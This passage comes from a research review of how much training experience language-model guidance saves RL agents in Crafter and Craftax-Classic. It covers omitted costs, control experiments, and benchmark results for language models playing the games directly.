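Dedieu and colleagues trained the PPO agent from Moon and colleagues on Craftax-Classic, so its results there can be compared directly with its results in Crafter. The agent earned 46.9% of the maximum reward in Crafter and 47.4% in Craftax-Classic. Its scores differed more, at 15.6% in Crafter and 10.7% in Craftax-Classic.

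Rewards therefore seem comparable between the two games, but scores may not be, because small differences in how often an agent reaches the rarest achievements can change the score a lot while hardly affecting the reward. Which game gives higher scores also varies. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored higher in Craftax-Classic than in Crafter, although both results varied widely between runs. Differences between PPO implementations could explain some of this.

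The world-model agents' reward is higher than SGA-ACR's by about four achievements per episode, which is far more than the difference between the two games. The exact differences in score are less reliable.

### Costs outside the learning curve

A learning curve starts at step zero, but the work often started earlier. The table lists costs that published curves tend to omit.

| Omitted cost | Example | How to account for it |
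|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | SGA-ACR makes at least 10,000 plans per million steps, with two or three calls each | Report the price and the waiting time |
| Demonstrations and recordings | SCOPE learned from 500,000 runs by a program that could already solve the tasks | Add their steps to the total |
| Captioners | ELLM's main captioner read the simulator's internal state | Give the baseline the same information |
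| Manuals and source code | SAMA's and SGA-ACR's language models read both | Let people use them to write subgoals for a rival agent |
| Resets and replays | SAMA's reported saving leaves out the steps that its agents replayed | Count every step |
| Pretrained policies | SAMA's MiniRTS agents started from another method's trained policy | Add the earlier training, or start every method from the same policy |
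| Text about the game | Crafter's rules have been public since 2021, so a language model may have learned them | Test on a renamed or altered game |

Pretraining can use more experience than all the training shown on the learning curve. Moon and colleagues cite a planning agent, MuZero + SPR, that scored 4.4% after a million steps of Crafter when trained from scratch. With pretraining it scored 16.4%, but the pretraining used 150 million steps of play by a novelty-seeking agent.

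It is reasonable to divide such a cost among all the tasks that benefit from it. If the preparation takes E steps and serves k tasks, the full saving on each task is

N_B / (N_A + E/k).

Suppose the language model reduces the steps for each task from one million to 500,000, and preparation takes five million steps, as the recordings did in Zhang, Li and colleagues' work on background knowledge. Without counting preparation, the saving (the baseline's steps divided by the method's) is 2. With preparation included, the saving for one task is 1/5.5 = 0.18, so the method needs 5.5 times as much experience as the baseline. It breaks even at ten tasks, and at 20 the saving is 1.33.

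The cost of training the language model on text about the game is the hardest to count. The model's makers paid it, and millions of users share the result, so the cost per experiment is close to zero. But the model may not have the same knowledge of the next environment. If its training data included Crafter's recipes, its good performance in Crafter is a poor guide to how much it would help with a machine that nobody has written about.

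### Fair controls

Even with all costs counted, a saving doesn't show what produced it. Subgoals bring an agent extra rewards and varied practice whether or not a language model chose them well. Five controls would help separate these effects:

- **Hand-written subgoals.** A person writes a list or a short program from the same information that the language model receives. If it works as well, the language model has saved the person some work but has not given the agent any special insight. SCOPE's hand-written subgoals did about as well as its language model's.
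- **Shuffled subgoals.** The researchers record the subgoals from one run and hand them out at random moments in another. Each subgoal appears as often as before, but it no longer fits the situation.
- **Random goals.** The agent receives subgoals drawn at random from the full list of permitted ones. Fan and colleagues' random choice among the proposer's plans is not such a test, because the agent still benefited from the model's judgement.
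- **Renamed or altered rules.** The researchers replace the names of items in everything the language model reads, and translate its answers back. The game stays the same, but common sense about wood and pickaxes no longer helps. They can also change the recipes, as *Mars* did, so that common sense misleads. SCOPE's renaming test had a different purpose, since it made the subgoals point to the wrong items.
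- **Equal compute.** The baseline trains until it has used as much time or money as the full method.

Suppose an agent scores 15% without subgoals, 16% with random subgoals, 16.5% with the language model's subgoals shuffled, and 18% with them unshuffled. In this invented example, one point of the three-point gain comes from having any goals, half a point from favouring useful ones, and 1.5 points from proposing them at the right time. If hand-written subgoals also reach 18%, a person could have supplied the whole gain.

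Small differences in score take many training runs to detect. Removing the success rates from SGA-ACR's prompts lowered its score by only 0.8 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 for the two versions. Each version would need about 13 runs for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

A comparison can look very different when agents are given equal compute instead of equal experience. Dedieu and colleagues' world-model agent took 759 minutes to train, while their best agent without a world model took 15 minutes and earned 55.5% of the maximum reward. In the time the first agent needs for one million steps, the second could train for about 50 million, though their results don't show how much reward it would earn by then.

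### Letting the language model play

The language model could also choose every action itself, with no RL agent to train. For several years this worked poorly in most games. BALROG is a collection of games for testing language models. When researchers introduced it, GPT-4o was the best model overall but made only 33% progress in Crafter, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. Progress is the share of Crafter's 22 achievements that the model unlocks in an episode, so it is closer to Crafter's reward than to its score. *AutoMem* (2026) notes that BALROG averages progress over only ten episodes by default.

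With enough help, a language model could outscore a trained RL agent by playing the game itself. Fan and colleagues compared SGA-ACR with SPRING, in which GPT-4 reads the Crafter paper and then plays. SPRING scored 27.3% with no RL training, while SGA-ACR scored 17.6% after a million steps. Two other methods in which GPT-4 played directly scored 8.3% and 11.7%.

Current models are much better. Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, list BALROG results from November 25, 2026, beside those of small agents that they trained themselves:

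| Player | What it sees | RL practice in the game | Achievements per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Text | None | 16.9 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Text | None | 15.0 | 68.2% |
| Small agent, 12.6 million parameters | Images | None (imitation only) | 9.0 | 40.7% |
| The same agent | Images | 50 million decisions | 18.5 | 84.0% |
| The same agent | Images | 1 billion decisions | 19.2 | 87.2% |

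GPT-6 Astra unlocked more achievements than Kim and colleagues' agent did after a million steps of training, and about six more than SGA-ACR. Measured by training steps alone, the saving would be infinite, because GPT-6 Astra took none. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-6 Astra read text descriptions while Kim and colleagues' agent saw images, and the versions of the game and the numbers of episodes differed. Even so, researchers who use a language model to train an agent for a million steps now need to explain why they don't have the language model play the game itself.

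Results from two agents suggest that demonstrations from a language model can replace a very large amount of practice. The small agent in the table first imitated about 4.4 million recorded decisions by a larger language model, then trained with RL, overtaking GPT-6 Astra within 50 million decisions. Shortly before 100 million, it was collecting diamonds in 29% of episodes. The plain PPO agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* reached 35% after ten billion steps without demonstrations. The comparison doesn't give an exact saving, because the two agents received different observations of the game and the published rates use different thresholds.

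Results on Crafter may also overstate how well language models perform, because their training data could have included text about the game. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of how they handle something new. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of abstract games with no instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

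This had changed by the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score of 62.7% when the model could keep only its own written notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. In the second setup, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A language model can therefore learn these games from very little experience without having read about them. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Crafter, by contrast, has random events and creatures that move unpredictably.

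Practice doesn't always help a language model the way it helps an RL agent. In early tests with a long board game, Epoch AI found that models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the median human player, but their higher scores don't show that they now improve with practice.

Direct play also costs money for every action, even if the model has played many times before. GPT-6 Astra's two best results on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 and $19,000. In Crafter, querying the model once every 200 steps takes 5,000 queries over a million steps of training. With one query per action, the same 5,000 queries would cover only about eight episodes of direct play at 632 steps each, the median length for the plain PPO agent. After training, an RL agent can play thousands of episodes without querying the language model if it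 no longer needs new subgoals.
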